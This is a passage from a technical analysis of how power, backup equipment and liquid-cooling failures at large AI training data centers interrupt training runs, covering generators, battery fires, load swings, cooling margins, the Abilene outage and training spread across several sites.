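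Large sites have so many backup engines that one will often fail to start. A 131 MW site needs 53 engines of 2.5 MW each. If each starts 99 times out of 100, the chance that at least one fails in a power cut is 41%. In the layout that Abudyak and colleagues describe, each pod has its own generator, so a failure takes down one pod. This would be a small loss for a cloud provider, but a synchronous job would stop until it could restart without those GPUs. If all the engines fed a common set of conductors and the site had three spares, the chance of a shortage would fall to about 0.2%. The common conductors would be a single point of failure unless the designer duplicated them.

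Fuel limits how long the generators can run. *SPARC* (2026), a study of how substation failures affect internet infrastructure, notes that the Tier Standard requires 12 hours of fuel at every Tier, since higher Tiers add spare equipment and paths but not a longer fuel reserve. One hyperscale operator says its reserve lasts up to 48 hours. The European standard EN 50600-2-2 requires fuel storage and a delivery contract but doesn't specify how many hours the fuel must last. Twelve hours of fuel would not have covered the day on diesel in Virginia without a delivery.

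Fuel deliveries are hard to arrange at this scale. At the 70 gallons per megawatt-hour used earlier, a 131 MW site burns about 9,200 gallons an hour, so an 8,000-gallon tanker truck would have to arrive every 52 minutes. A 1 GW site would need one about every seven minutes. In a regional blackout, every other site with generators needs the same trucks. During the Spanish blackout in 2025, an Airbus data center in Madrid ran critically short of diesel because suppliers could not keep up, according to Lawrence. In the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 65% of 310 respondents covered fuel supplies in their risk assessments.

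### Failures that backup equipment adds

UPS units, transfer switches and generators can all fail, and some of these failures stop the computers while the grid is working. When the Uptime Institute asked 129 operators to name up to three causes of power-related outages, the most common answers were UPS failures (39%), failures of transfer switches such as those at the utility supply (34%), and generator failures (28%).

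The survey counts only outages and leaves out every power cut during which backup equipment worked, so it does not show that the equipment is counterproductive. Nearly all the data centers it covers also have a UPS and generators, so a grid failure there causes an outage only when something else fails too. Sites without backup can lose a lot of production. Lawrence cites Applied Digital, a former host for cryptocurrency mining that now builds AI data centers, which lost more than $60 million in production in an early 2024 outage at a site without redundant power.

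Batteries can also catch fire. Lithium-ion cells can enter thermal runaway, a chemical reaction that produces heat faster than the cell can shed it and spreads to neighboring cells. Donnellan and colleagues report that major data center fires have gradually become more frequent, and name lithium-ion batteries in UPS systems as a clear contributing factor. They add that the rise may partly reflect the number of new buildings, and do not give a fire rate per site or per battery.

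Individual cases show how far the damage can reach:

- In September 2024 a lithium-ion system exploded and burned in the third-floor battery rooms of a Digital Realty data center in Singapore, according to EPRI's *Failure Event* page. Servers suffered significant disruption, but nobody was hurt.
- In 2025 a battery went into thermal runaway while workers were removing it from a South Korean government facility. The fire disrupted hundreds of systems and permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data.
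- In June 2026 a fire started in a battery room at an STT data center in New Delhi. Bizo reports extensive damage and possibly a loss of data.

The Korean fire is the kind of event that could cost a training run its model, if every checkpoint were in the same building.

Bizo recommends a sequence of defenses against battery fires, starting with lithium iron phosphate cells, which are less likely to fail than cells with nickel and cobalt and release heat more slowly when they do. A battery management system can disconnect a cell that behaves abnormally, and barriers between cells and cabinets slow the spread of heat. If a fire starts, the inert gases that many data centers use delay it by only a few minutes. The batteries need to be cooled with water, probably for at least an hour, with enough drainage to protect the rest of the building.

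Fire suppression can cause an outage. The share of outages that operators attributed to it rose by six percentage points in Uptime's 2025 survey, possibly because some systems went off by accident. The question had only 96 answers, so a handful of cases could account for the change.

Small battery units in the racks limit an electrical fault to one rack, but they also put a fire risk beside the GPUs. Bizo says a fire there is difficult to contain and that the water used to fight it can damage the hardware. A central battery room behind fire-rated walls keeps a fire away from the chips, but its loss can leave a whole hall without battery backup.

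### Why training power swings

Training also strains power equipment when nothing has failed, because the GPUs in a synchronous job all use far less power while they wait for one another's results. *EasyRider* reports that the power draw of an Nvidia H100 can fall by 80% almost instantly. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the demand from 100,000 of them could drop by 56 MW within milliseconds and rise again just as quickly.

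Other events cause longer swings. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) lists network delays, which can leave the GPUs idle for up to a few seconds, and the end of a run, when no other job may be ready to start. It puts the power dip during a checkpoint at milliseconds, but Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) says that power drops steeply and returns tens of seconds later. The longer figure fits Lablup's save times, though saving in the background should make the dip much shorter.

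Power demand from cloud computing and inference fluctuates less than demand from training because thousands of unrelated jobs rise and fall at different times. Google data that Ontiveros and colleagues reproduce suggest fluctuations of about 15 MW at an AI data center, compared with 1.5 MW at a cloud data center.

On a large grid, one site's swing is small. PJM's load was close to 100,000 MW during the July 2026 event, so 56 MW would have been less than 0.1% of it. At an islanded site with a peak of 131 MW, the same swing is more than 40% of the plant's output. Ontiveros and colleagues say that fossil-fuel generators can change output by 5 to 50 MW a minute, far too slowly to follow a change that takes milliseconds. The spinning rotors absorb or supply the difference, speeding up when the load falls and slowing down when it returns.

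*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) simulated an AI training load powered by eight 40 MVA gas turbines, just enough for the maximum load. The turbines rode through the voltage spikes, but their output followed every rise and fall of the training job. The study concludes that this variation could damage the turbines, making them unsuitable for AI training unless software or other equipment smooths the load. It finds them better suited to data centers with a steady load.

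Damage to a generator builds up with repeated swings in training load. One swing every five seconds adds up to more than six million a year, and each one twists the shaft and changes the turbine's temperature a little. Metal can crack after enough cycles even if the stress in each one is well below the metal's strength. The effect is worse if the swings match a natural frequency of the machinery or the grid. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) studies how slow, regular swings in training load can set generators oscillating. It uses typical load patterns because data from real sites are scarce.

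### Reports of damaged equipment

The fullest account of such damage at working sites is a Bloomberg investigation, published by Fortune in August 2026. Malik (2026), in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, interviewed more than three dozen people, including equipment suppliers, developers, grid operators and insurers. Almost all of them said that the physical stress was evident. The specific claims rest on very different sources:

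| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Some batteries that smooth the load needed replacing within months or even weeks | The Uptime Institute, and unnamed people who work with operators |
| Turbines cracked at much smaller data centers in the UK | Andrew Cunningham, chief executive of GeoPura, which supplies hydrogen for fuel cells that smooth power |
| Gas turbines developed cracks at xAI's Colossus in Memphis | One unnamed person |
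| Cranks broke off small gas engines | Several unnamed people |
| Some data centers have uptime closer to 80% | One unnamed person involved in financing them |

The battery claim has the best support, because the Uptime Institute works with many operators and does not sell batteries. Cunningham gave his name but has a commercial interest in the problem. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, did not respond to Bloomberg about the cracks. The same unnamed person said that xAI had installed batteries to relieve the turbines. Ontiveros and colleagues reported a year earlier that Colossus used Tesla's large Megapack batteries, which supports this person's account of the batteries but not of the cracks.

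The 80% figure is the most striking and the least well supported. If it meant that a whole site was idle for 20% of the year, a site with 100,000 GPUs would lose about $420 million at the rental price. But the source did not say how many sites the figure covers, whether they train models or serve customers, or how much of the lost time came from power equipment. The figure could also include failed chips and unfinished construction. The turbine calculation above predicts far less downtime for a plant with even one spare, so if the 80% figure is right, most of the lost time must come from something other than ordinary independent breakdowns.

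Fortune's version of the story says the developer of a 2.67 GW campus in West Texas moved the start of its power supply from 2027 to 2028 to allow engineering time for the 99.999% reliability that Microsoft required. The Business Standard version, Malik's *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, reports the delay but omits Microsoft and the 99.999% figure without explanation, so the requirement is best treated as unconfirmed.

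### Smoothing the load

Software can raise the low points of power swings by running filler workloads, calculations whose only purpose is to keep the GPUs drawing power while they wait. Ardestani and colleagues describe Meta's version, which can draw up to 800 watts per GPU, is switched on with a single setting, and is designed to interfere as little as possible with the real job. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that filler costs tens of millions of dollars a year in electricity at a gigawatt site. That is plausible, since an extra 50 MW around the clock would cost about $37 million a year at Epoch AI's average price.

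Filler computation works only while the chips and their software are running, so it cannot soften the drop in power demand when a job crashes and its servers go down. Song and colleagues also find that software is generally too slow to correct an imbalance caused by a grid fault, and they treat it as a supplement to other measures.

Operators can lower the peaks in power draw by capping each chip below its maximum. This makes the swings smaller and leaves a margin in the breakers and transformers, but it slows the chips somewhat. Meta began with a conservative limit of 960 watts per GPU, and its engineers estimate that raising the limit would improve performance by 2 to 3%. They chose the limit to fit the cluster within its power supply and treated smoothing as a separate problem. A 2% slowdown would cost a 100,000-GPU site $42 million a year at the rental price, more than the yearly cost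 of a full set of UPS units and generators.

Batteries avoid both problems by absorbing power when the GPUs wait and releasing it when they compute. EasyRider puts them in the rack, where capacitors and inductors filter the fastest changes and batteries handle the slower ones. A jump in power that took milliseconds then reaches the rest of the site spread over 30 seconds or more. This system protects everything upstream of the rack, including the UPS, the transformers and any turbines, whereas a large battery beside the power plant protects the turbines but not the equipment between the battery and the racks.

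A battery's size largely determines how long it lasts. If a site's power falls by 56 MW for one second in every five, a battery that evens this out has to absorb and release about 215 MWh a day. A UPS battery that holds five minutes of the site's 131 MW peak stores only 11 MWh, so it would go through the equivalent of 20 full cycles a day, spread over many shallow ones. Within a year it would reach the few thousand cycles that lithium batteries typically last, which is consistent with the early replacements in Bloomberg's account. A four-hour battery doing the same job would go through less than half a cycle a day.

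A central battery may also struggle to react in time, because it has to measure the load, send a command and change its output before the swing ends. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) calls control this fast and precise an open challenge. Methods that reschedule computing work take minutes to hours, which is too slow for swings that last seconds or less.

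Placing batteries near the load need not add much to the cost of power. In Newkirk and colleagues' solar designs, moving a small share of the storage into the data halls, in blocks of about 2 MW of load and storage combined, changed the lifetime cost of energy by 1% or less compared with keeping it all in one place. Their base alternating-current design assumes that these units can handle the power swings from training, but the model uses hourly steps, so it does not test this assumption.

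An islanded site that relies on batteries to protect its turbines also needs spare batteries, because a fault in the smoothing system would expose every turbine to the full swing in power demand at once. Filler workloads and power caps may be too expensive to use all year, but the operator can switch them on while crews repair the batteries.

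## Loss of cooling

A site can lose its cooling while its power supply still works. If the coolant stops moving, the heat stays in the rack and the chips get hotter. They slow down to produce less heat (throttling) and switch off if that isn't enough.

### How fast the chips heat up

The heating rate depends on the power going in and on how much material there is to absorb it:

heating rate = P / (m × c)

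P is the heat in watts, m is the mass in kilograms that absorbs it, and c is the specific heat, the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree. Water has a specific heat of about 4,190 joules and copper about 385, so a kilogram of water absorbs about as much heat as 11 kilograms of copper for the same temperature rise.

A rack at Microsoft's Atlanta site draws about 140 kW. Assuming its metal and coolant have the same heat capacity as 100 kg of water, the rack would warm by 140,000 ÷ (100 × 4,190) = 0.33°C a second without cooling, or 10°C in 30 seconds. A rack with twice that heat capacity would warm half as fast.

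This estimate treats the rack as one lump at one temperature, as *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) does in a model of six racks that share a coolant distribution unit. The model counts the chips, heat spreaders, cold plates, copper manifold and water in the loop as thermal mass, and includes some heat loss through the chassis to the room. But once the coolant stops flowing, a GPU's heat mainly warms its own cold plate and the water inside it while metal elsewhere in the rack stays cool, so the GPU heats up faster than the rack average.

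| Object | Heat | Assumed thermal mass | Heating rate | Time to warm by 25°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rack | 140 kW | 100 kg of water | 0.33°C a second | 75 seconds |
| Server cartridge | 5 kW | 25 kg at 500 joules per kg and degree | 0.4°C a second | about a minute |
| One GPU and its cold plate | 1 kW | 0.5 kg of copper and 0.1 kg of water | 1.6°C a second | 15 seconds |

The cartridge figures come from *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a design study for data centers in space. It concludes that protective hardware must cut the power within a few seconds, because moving the work to other machines takes too long.

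DCD's *Accelsius tests ability to cool 4500 watt chips* reports that Nvidia's GPUs throttle at about 87°C, so a GPU that normally runs at about 62°C would have a 25°C margin. In the 2025 test, Accelsius, which sells liquid cooling, supplied its equipment with water as warm as 40°C, and the hottest GPU in a fully loaded 250 kW rack stayed below the limit. The coolant flowed throughout, so the test shows how much margin a working system can have but not how long that margin would last if cooling failed.

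Measurements of what happens when coolant stops flowing are older and come from ordinary servers. In *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (2017), Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia switched off both coolant pumps of a 14-server rack at Binghamton University, timed how long the processors ran before they throttled, and turned the pumps back on before the heat could damage anything. The times below are for the server model with the hottest processors.

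| Processor load | Coolant supplied at 45°C | Coolant supplied at 20°C |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 23 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 25% | 56 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Idle | 305 seconds | 353 seconds |

The load mattered more than the coolant temperature. Hot chips also leak more current, so at full load with 45°C coolant the processors drew 6% more power before throttling reduced their draw. The formula leaves this out, so it is slightly optimistic.

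Those processors were rated at 160 W. A GPU that draws 1 kW produces about six times the heat, so on the same cold plate, with the same margin, it would throttle after about four seconds instead of 23. GPU cold plates are probably larger, which adds time. Together with the 15 seconds calculated above, this suggests that a GPU at full load has between a few seconds and about 15 seconds before it throttles.

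Vendors give similar or shorter times. Supermicro (2026), which makes servers, warns that a small drop in pressure can cause throttling or hardware failure within seconds. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* claims that a high-power chip can reach its temperature limit in under a second. A 1 kW chip would warm by 25°C in one second only if its heat spread into about 100 grams of copper and no water. Vertiv's figure therefore fits a chip that has lost contact with its cold plate better than one whose coolant has stopped flowing. Both companies sell cooling equipment, but the arithmetic supports times measured in seconds.

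Fifteen seconds is too short to save a checkpoint on a cluster like Lablup's, where each save took 18 to 32 seconds. Reducing the load gives some extra time, since the Binghamton processors lasted more than twice as long at 25% load as at full load. A control system that limits the load on every GPU as soon as the coolant flow drops could therefore give a standby pump time to start.

### Why the pumps need backup power

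Air-cooled halls can tolerate a loss of cooling for longer because the air in the room absorbs heat while the generators start. According to slides from the Uptime Institute (2023), cooling failures are tolerable for minutes rather than seconds. A liquid-cooled hall holds much less coolant than air. Davis (2026) concludes in *Liquid cooling will not outgrow its high-density niche*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute, that the pumps in the coolant distribution units usually need at least UPS power to keep running until the generators take over. She adds that operators still rarely put building equipment on a UPS.

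Coolant pumps can stop without a power cut. The variable-frequency drives that set the speed of many of these pumps can shut off when the voltage sags by 10 to 15%, according to Vertiv, stopping the flow. Computers normally keep running through a sag that shallow, so the GPUs can continue at full power without coolant, even at a site like Atlanta that has no UPS for its GPUs.

Backing up the coolant pumps takes a small fraction of the UPS capacity needed to back up the chips. Vertiv pairs a UPS of 90 to 120 kVA with three coolant distribution units that together cool 4 MW, so the pumps need UPS capacity equal to only 2 to 3% of the load they cool. The 100,000-GPU site used in the cost calculations, with 106 MW of computing load, would need about 2.4 to 3.2 MW. At the rough UPS price of $0.8–1.0 million per megawatt derived earlier, this would cost $250,000 to $410,000 a year. A single restart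 costs about $360,000, so a UPS for the pumps pays for itself if it prevents roughly one restart a year, compared with 30 to 40 for a UPS that backs up the GPUs.

Vertiv argues that the pumps should have their own UPS rather than share one with the computers. Pump motors can draw up to 1.5 times their normal current at startup, which can trip a UPS sized for servers, and their drives distort the current the servers receive. Vertiv sells the separate unit, and a larger shared UPS could absorb the startup surge. At a site with no UPS for its GPUs, the pumps would need their own.

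### Cold water in reserve

Running pumps carry the heat only as far as the building's loop. If the site relies on chillers, they stop in a power cut too, and they take minutes to restart. Operators bridge that gap with a tank of cold water. The time it lasts is the heat that the water can absorb divided by the heat that the chips produce:

time = (mass of water × 4,190 × usable temperature rise) / P

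A tank of 1,000 cubic meters holds a million kilograms of water. If the water can warm by 10°C before it is too warm to cool the chips, it can absorb 41.9 billion joules, which is the heat from a 100 MW load for about 7 minutes. This calculation assumes the tank's size, the 10°C rise, and that warm returning water does not mix with the cold water still in the tank.

Vendors' designs give similar figures. A 2024 reference design from Schneider Electric has a 28-cubic-meter storage tank for about 5 MW of cooling, with a stated endurance of five minutes. The formula gives about four minutes for that tank with a 10°C rise. Water in the pipes, or a load below full capacity, could account for the difference. The chillers take up to three minutes to restart fully, which leaves two minutes for the generators to start and for any other delays.

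The tank's size depends largely on how quickly the chillers restart. Trane's *Air-cooled chillers deliver Rapid Restart capability* (2024) gives 250 seconds to full load for chillers with its fast-restart feature, and 15 minutes to 80% load for chillers without it. The table applies the formula to a 100 MW site, assuming no cooling until the restart is complete.

| Time until the chillers are back | Water needed at 10°C of margin |
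|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 430 cubic meters |
| 250 seconds | 600 cubic meters |
| 15 minutes | 2,150 cubic meters |

The water in a closed loop can also absorb some heat after cooling fails. Microsoft compares the initial fill of its Atlanta loop to the yearly water use of 20 homes, which is about 7,600 cubic meters at 100,000 gallons per home. If that water serves the whole 636 MW site and all of it could warm by 10°C, it would absorb the site's heat for about eight minutes. The actual time would be shorter because the water returning from the racks is already warm.

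How much thermal storage a site needs depends on whether its GPUs keep running in a power cut. GPUs without a UPS stop producing heat when the grid fails, and the chillers can restart while the job reloads. Storage matters more at such a site if other equipment carries the GPUs through a short voltage dip that trips the chillers, because the GPUs would then produce full heat for the several minutes the chillers need to restart.

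Tanks can also cut electricity bills. According to the Uptime Institute, most data centers with thermal storage run it alongside the chillers, so that stored cold can replace some chiller power when demand is high. Stored cold could also help a site meet a request to cut its power use without slowing its chips, but fully cooling a 100 MW load for four hours would take about 34,000 cubic meters of water warming by 10°C. Ice holds about eight times as much cold per kilogram, though making it uses more energy. Draining a tank in the afternoon to save money leaves less stored cold if the chillers fail that evening.

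### Where the spare equipment goes

Each stage between the chip and the outside air can fail, and the time available differs greatly from one to the next.

| What fails | What loses cooling | Time before chips throttle | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pump in a coolant distribution unit | Nothing, if the others can carry the full flow | Not applicable | A spare pump, or a spare unit |
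| A whole coolant distribution unit | The racks it serves | Seconds | One or two spare units on shared pipes |
| A pipe in the racks' loop | Every rack on that loop | Seconds | Two loops, with valves to isolate a section |
| All pumps in the building's loop | Every hall on the loop | Half a minute or more | Spare pumps on backup power |
| Chillers | Every hall they serve | Minutes, with a tank | Spare chillers and stored water |

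*The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026), by the data center operator Equinix, lists spare pumps, duplicate power connections inside each coolant distribution unit, and spare units within the building as forms of redundancy. Few sites have all of these. *Consensus and confusion in liquid cooling maintenance* (Davis, 2026) describes two common arrangements. In small deployments, the unit usually sits in the rack and belongs to the team that runs the computers. It may contain spare pumps or valves, but a second unit is uncommon. Large deployments tend to use units of hundreds of kilowatts or more, which serve whole rows and belong to the building's staff. Operators commonly install one or two more of these than the load needs, but are less likely to duplicate the parts inside each one.

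A 4 MW group of coolant distribution units serves 28 Atlanta-type racks, or about 2,000 GPUs. If there is no spare unit, losing the group would stop a synchronous job.

Spare pumps also have to maintain the full flow when one pump fails. The Binghamton rack had two pumps in series, described as redundant, but the flow fell to 68% of normal with one off. At that flow, the same heat warms the coolant by 47% more as it passes through the rack, so a 10°C rise becomes nearly 15°C. A rack with plenty of margin can tolerate that, but one that already runs on warm coolant might throttle.

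Switching to a spare unit is harder with liquid cooling than with air. In an air-cooled hall, a spare air conditioner blows into the same room. Spare liquid equipment has to connect through pipes and valves, and Davis notes in her January analysis that switching units causes turbulence that engineers find hard to predict. The model of six racks on one distribution unit also has to limit how quickly valves open, because a sudden change can send a pressure surge through the loop that is stronger than the pipes can withstand. The changeover therefore has to be fast enough to prevent overheating without damaging the pipes. Running all the units continuously at part load, which ICT Today (2025) describes as common, largely avoids the problem, because the remaining units only have to speed up when one fails.

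NTT's liquid cooling systems have spare distribution units and two loops. Staff can isolate part of a loop, so a leak or a repair doesn't stop everything. In DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking*, NTT's product chief, Bruno Berti, said the company had not had a major failure. It had more than 200 MW of liquid-cooled capacity in the US at the time. Berti also said liquid cooling is more complicated than air cooling and has more ways to fail.

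Davis suggested to DCD that operators who need both liquid cooling and high availability may do better moving the work to another server than building in spare pumps and pipes. This suits inference, but a synchronous training job would have to stop and restart on spare machines, losing about 1.5 hours, unless the operator has divided it into groups that can drop out separately, as Meta has. Davis also thinks manufacturers have had little reason to make redundancy easier, since their main customers, who train AI models, put cooling performance first and usually lose no revenue immediately when a job stops.

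### Leaks, contamination and freezing

When a cooling loop leaks, the operator must either let coolant escape or shut off the flow. If the loop has no valves to isolate the damaged part, staff have to stop the whole loop, and its racks must power down at almost the same time or they will overheat. Colovore, a data center company in California, told DCD that it uses large, thick pipes at low flow rates because a break in a high-pressure pipe can become a bigger problem.

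Temperature is a poor early sign of a leak, because servers and the air around them warm slowly. *Smart IoT-Based Leak Forecasting and Detection for Energy-Efficient Liquid Cooling* (2025) found that coolant pressure and humidity clearly distinguished leaks from normal operation, while temperature readings during leaks overlapped with normal ones. Its detection model caught 97% of leaks, and a forecasting model could give about two hours' notice of gradual ones. That is ample time to save a checkpoint and isolate a rack, but the study is a proof of concept and does not report results from working data centers.

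Cooling can also fail slowly through contamination. Cold plates carry coolant through very narrow channels, which particles, corrosion products or bacterial growth can clog. Spare pumps do not help because they circulate the same fluid, so contamination in a shared loop can be a common-cause failure for every rack on it. The risk also depends on the coolant. In her June analysis, Davis reports that operators are settling on PG25, a mixture of 75% water and 25% propylene glycol. Deionized water carries heat better and takes less energy to pump, but it picks up contaminants and metal ions from the equipment more readily and needs closer treatment. Operators have accepted PG25's lower performance because their staff already know it from building loops.

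A control system can hide the early stages of a cooling failure by pumping harder to keep the chips at the same temperature. Electronic Design's *The Hidden Signals Inside a Liquid-Cooling System* therefore recommends tracking how hard the cooling system is working as well as the temperature. It recommends using loss of flow and high chip temperature to trigger fast automatic protection, and particle counts, dissolved metals and corrosion inhibitor levels to plan maintenance.

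Freezing mainly threatens the outdoor part of the system. Water expands as it freezes and can split the thin tubes of a cooler, and the leak may not appear until the ice melts. Water rarely freezes while it is moving and carrying heat from the chips. The danger rises when a power cut stops the pumps and the chips together, or when a new building has only a few racks running. A 25% glycol mixture gives some protection because it freezes at about −10°C. Operators can also heat exposed pipes, keep water circulating on backup power, or drain equipment that is not in use. Extra coolers protect against breakdowns, but they are all exposed to the same cold.

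### Water supply or electricity

Each kilogram of water that evaporates in a cooling tower carries away about 2.4 million joules of heat. If evaporation removes all the heat, a 100 MW load needs about 150 cubic meters of water an hour, or 3,600 a day (roughly 940,000 gallons). Towers also need more water to flush out the minerals that evaporation leaves behind.

A loss of water supply leaves much more time to respond than a pump failure. Water absorbs nearly 60 times as much heat when it evaporates as when it warms by 10°C. The 1,000 cubic meters that would last seven minutes as a cold store would therefore last nearly seven hours as a supply for the cooling towers. In that time, a site could save a checkpoint and reduce its load, or switch to another water source. Replacing the water main for a week would take a tank of about 25,000 cubic meters.

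Closed loops avoid dependence on a water main. Oracle (2025) expects each building at Abilene to use about 12,625 gallons a year to maintain its closed cooling system and water quality. An evaporative system for a building of the same size, about 103 MW of computing load, would use that much in about 20 minutes. Microsoft designed the water in its Atlanta loop to last more than six years, and replaces it only if its chemistry requires it.

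Chillers need 20 MW of electricity to remove 100 MW of heat, assuming an ordinary ratio of five units of heat moved for each unit of electricity. Running them all year at Epoch AI's average electricity price would cost $14.6 million, though chillers that can use cold outdoor air directly in winter use less electricity. If the grid connection limits the size of the site, the power used by the chillers is also unavailable for computing.

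Dry coolers avoid both drawbacks for most of the year, but they need warm coolant, which leaves less time before throttling when the flow stops. In the Binghamton test, the warmer supply shortened that time by about a third at full load.

| System | Water for 100 MW of heat | Main use of electricity | What is most likely to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | Up to 3,600 cubic meters a day, plus flushing | Fans and pumps | Loss of the water supply |
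| Closed loop with chillers | One fill, then very little | Compressors, about 20 MW | Loss of power, then a slow restart |
| Closed loop with dry coolers | One fill, then very little | Fans and pumps | Very hot weather |

At a site with reliable power, a closed loop removes water as an outside supply that could fail. Where the grid is weak, chillers increase the site's dependence on it, and an operator with a dependable water source might reasonably choose cooling towers instead.

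### The outage at Abilene

The best-known cooling failure at a frontier AI site happened early in 2026 at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Crusoe owns and Oracle leases to run computing for OpenAI. Citing unnamed people familiar with the incident, Bloomberg reported that winter weather had affected some of the liquid-cooling machinery and that buildings had gone offline for days (*Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center*, 2026, reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2026). It described the outage as one of the reliability problems that had strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe.

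Both companies told Bloomberg that their relationship was strong and the site was progressing quickly, but neither addressed the outage. OpenAI declined to comment, and none of the three has published a cause. "Winter weather" could mean frozen equipment, a disturbance in the power supply to the pumps, or a fault in the controls. Axios later attributed the shutdown to power as well as cooling equipment, which goes further than Bloomberg's account.

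Much of the public argument about the story was over whether Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand the campus from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW, which is a separate matter from the outage. On March 9 Oracle called the coverage of Abilene "false and incorrect", according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. That phrase is broad enough to cover the outage, but the details Oracle then gave were about leases and construction, and in another post the next day it insisted that the site was on schedule. An OpenAI executive, Sachin Katti, confirmed that the company had considered expanding Abilene and chosen other locations. The end of the expansion plan is not evidence of how bad the outage was, and Oracle did not clearly deny the outage in its rebuttal.

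The size of the outage is also uncertain. Bloomberg did not say how many buildings were affected, and Tom's Hardware wrote of "several", though only two were fully operating in March. Epoch AI's estimates for the finished campus imply about 127,000 H100-equivalents in each of its eight buildings. If both operating buildings had been full of chips and had stopped for three days, the lost computing would have been worth about $44 million at the rental price, and each building's availability for the year could not have exceeded 99.2%. With fewer chips, the loss would have been smaller. Tom's Hardware reports that the two buildings ran both training and inference, but not whether a large training job was running when they went down.

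## Training spread over several sites

A company with chips in another state could lose much less in an outage like the one at Abilene. How much less depends on whether the second site stores copies of the model, takes over the job when the first site fails, or runs part of the job all the time. Companies mostly want a second site to run part of the job all the time, but this can make outages more frequent.

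### Copies elsewhere and spare chips elsewhere

Storing checkpoints at another site is cheap. One of Lablup's 1.3 TB checkpoints would take 35 minutes to send over a 5 Gbps link, and one of Reflection AI's 7.7 TB checkpoints would take 3.4 hours. Keeping ten of the larger ones would cost about $1,500 a month at $20 per terabyte, a typical cloud storage price.

If a fire destroyed a site with 100,000 GPUs 60 days into a run, a company with no copy of the model elsewhere would lose $346 million of computing at the rental price used earlier. Sending a copy to another site every day would cut the loss to about a day's work, or $6 million. To resume the run, the company would also need the training data and software at the new site. Each extra copy creates another opportunity for someone to steal the model.

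A copy preserves the work, but the company needs free chips at another site to continue it. Keeping 100,000 GPUs idle for emergencies would waste $2.1 billion of computing a year, so in practice the chips at the second site would be running other jobs, which would have to stop when the training job arrived.

Moving the job is therefore worthwhile only in long outages. Assume training is worth $5 per GPU-hour and the work it displaces is worth $2.40. If checkpoints are copied off-site once a day, the moved job has to repeat half a day of training on average, because the newest checkpoint is inaccessible at the failed site. Moving is then better than waiting only if the outage lasts longer than about 23 hours. More frequent copies would lower that threshold.

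### One job on two sites

If a synchronous job needs both sites, their availabilities multiply. Two sites at 99.9% each give 99.8%, which doubles the downtime from 8.8 to 17.5 hours a year. If the job can continue on one site, it stops completely only when both are down. The table assumes that every arrangement has the same total number of chips, divided equally, and that sites fail independently, and it leaves out restarts.

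| Arrangement | Hours a year with no training | Computing lost, in hours of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Two sites, job needs both | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Two sites, job can continue on one | 0.01 | 8.8 |
| Four sites, job needs all | 35 | 35 |
| Four sites, job can continue on the rest | almost none | 8.8 |

Splitting a training job evenly between two sites does not increase the computing it gets on average, even if the job can continue after losing one site, because each site fails as often as a single site would. The split does protect the run against a long stop. If one site is down for a week, the run loses three and a half days of progress instead of seven, although there are now two sites that can have a week-long outage.

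Restarts make the difference larger. If each site has ten one-minute outages a year, a job that needs both sites will restart 20 times and lose about 30 hours to repeated work and reloading, twice as much as a job at one site. The job also stops if the network link between the sites fails. If the link and each site are 99.9% available, all three are available together 99.7% of the time.

### What Microsoft's network is for

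Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia with a dedicated network called the AI WAN (wide area network), and it plans to add other sites under construction in the US. The company has deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for the network, some new and some bought years ago and repurposed. That increased its total fiber mileage by more than 25% in a year. Engineers also adjusted the software that directs the traffic and made the routes as direct as possible.

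Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said the company spreads training over several sites because training now needs more infrastructure than one or even two data centers can hold. Microsoft built the second site far from the first because land and power were available there. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at Microsoft, described a network of sites supporting one job.

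Microsoft does not claim that a job could survive the loss of a site. Russinovich described an ordinary synchronous job, in which a second site adds to the downtime. The risk may be small if both sites are very reliable. If Wisconsin matched the 99.99% availability that Microsoft says it can achieve at Atlanta, where the GPUs have no generators or UPS, a job that needed both sites would lose about 1.75 hours a year, plus the time spent on restarts.

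Microsoft also lists work that separate sites could do more independently, including fine-tuning, evaluation and generating synthetic training data. If each site did a different kind of work, an outage at one would directly stop only its own work, though other sites might soon run short of the results they need from it. Microsoft has not published how it divides the work.

The distance between the sites is a modest obstacle. Light in a fiber covers the roughly 1,100 km in about 5 milliseconds, while a training step on Meta's largest clusters took about 20 seconds. The amount of data the sites must exchange is a harder problem, because in ordinary data-parallel training every copy of the model exchanges its results with the others at every step.

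### Training that continues without a site

The most detailed results on training that tolerates failures across sites come from Google. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divide the chips into groups called learners, each with a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. DiLoCo is an earlier method in which the copies train separately and combine their changes only at intervals. The new version works as follows:

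1. Each learner trains without waiting for the others.
2. The software divides the model into 24 fragments. At every step, a central program called the syncer collects one fragment from the learners, so each fragment comes up once every 24 steps.
3. The syncer needs only one learner to respond. It waits a little longer for others if there is time, then combines what it has, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data.
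4. The learners receive the combined fragment and carry on. A learner that has been away for long first copies the current state from a healthy one.

Meta's fault-tolerant groups, described earlier, also let a failed group drop out, but they exchange results at every step. Google's learners can train separately for up to 24 steps, so they need much less communication. In one simulated configuration, keeping the chips busy 90% of the time required 104 gigabits per second of bandwidth with ordinary training and 1.7 with Google's method.

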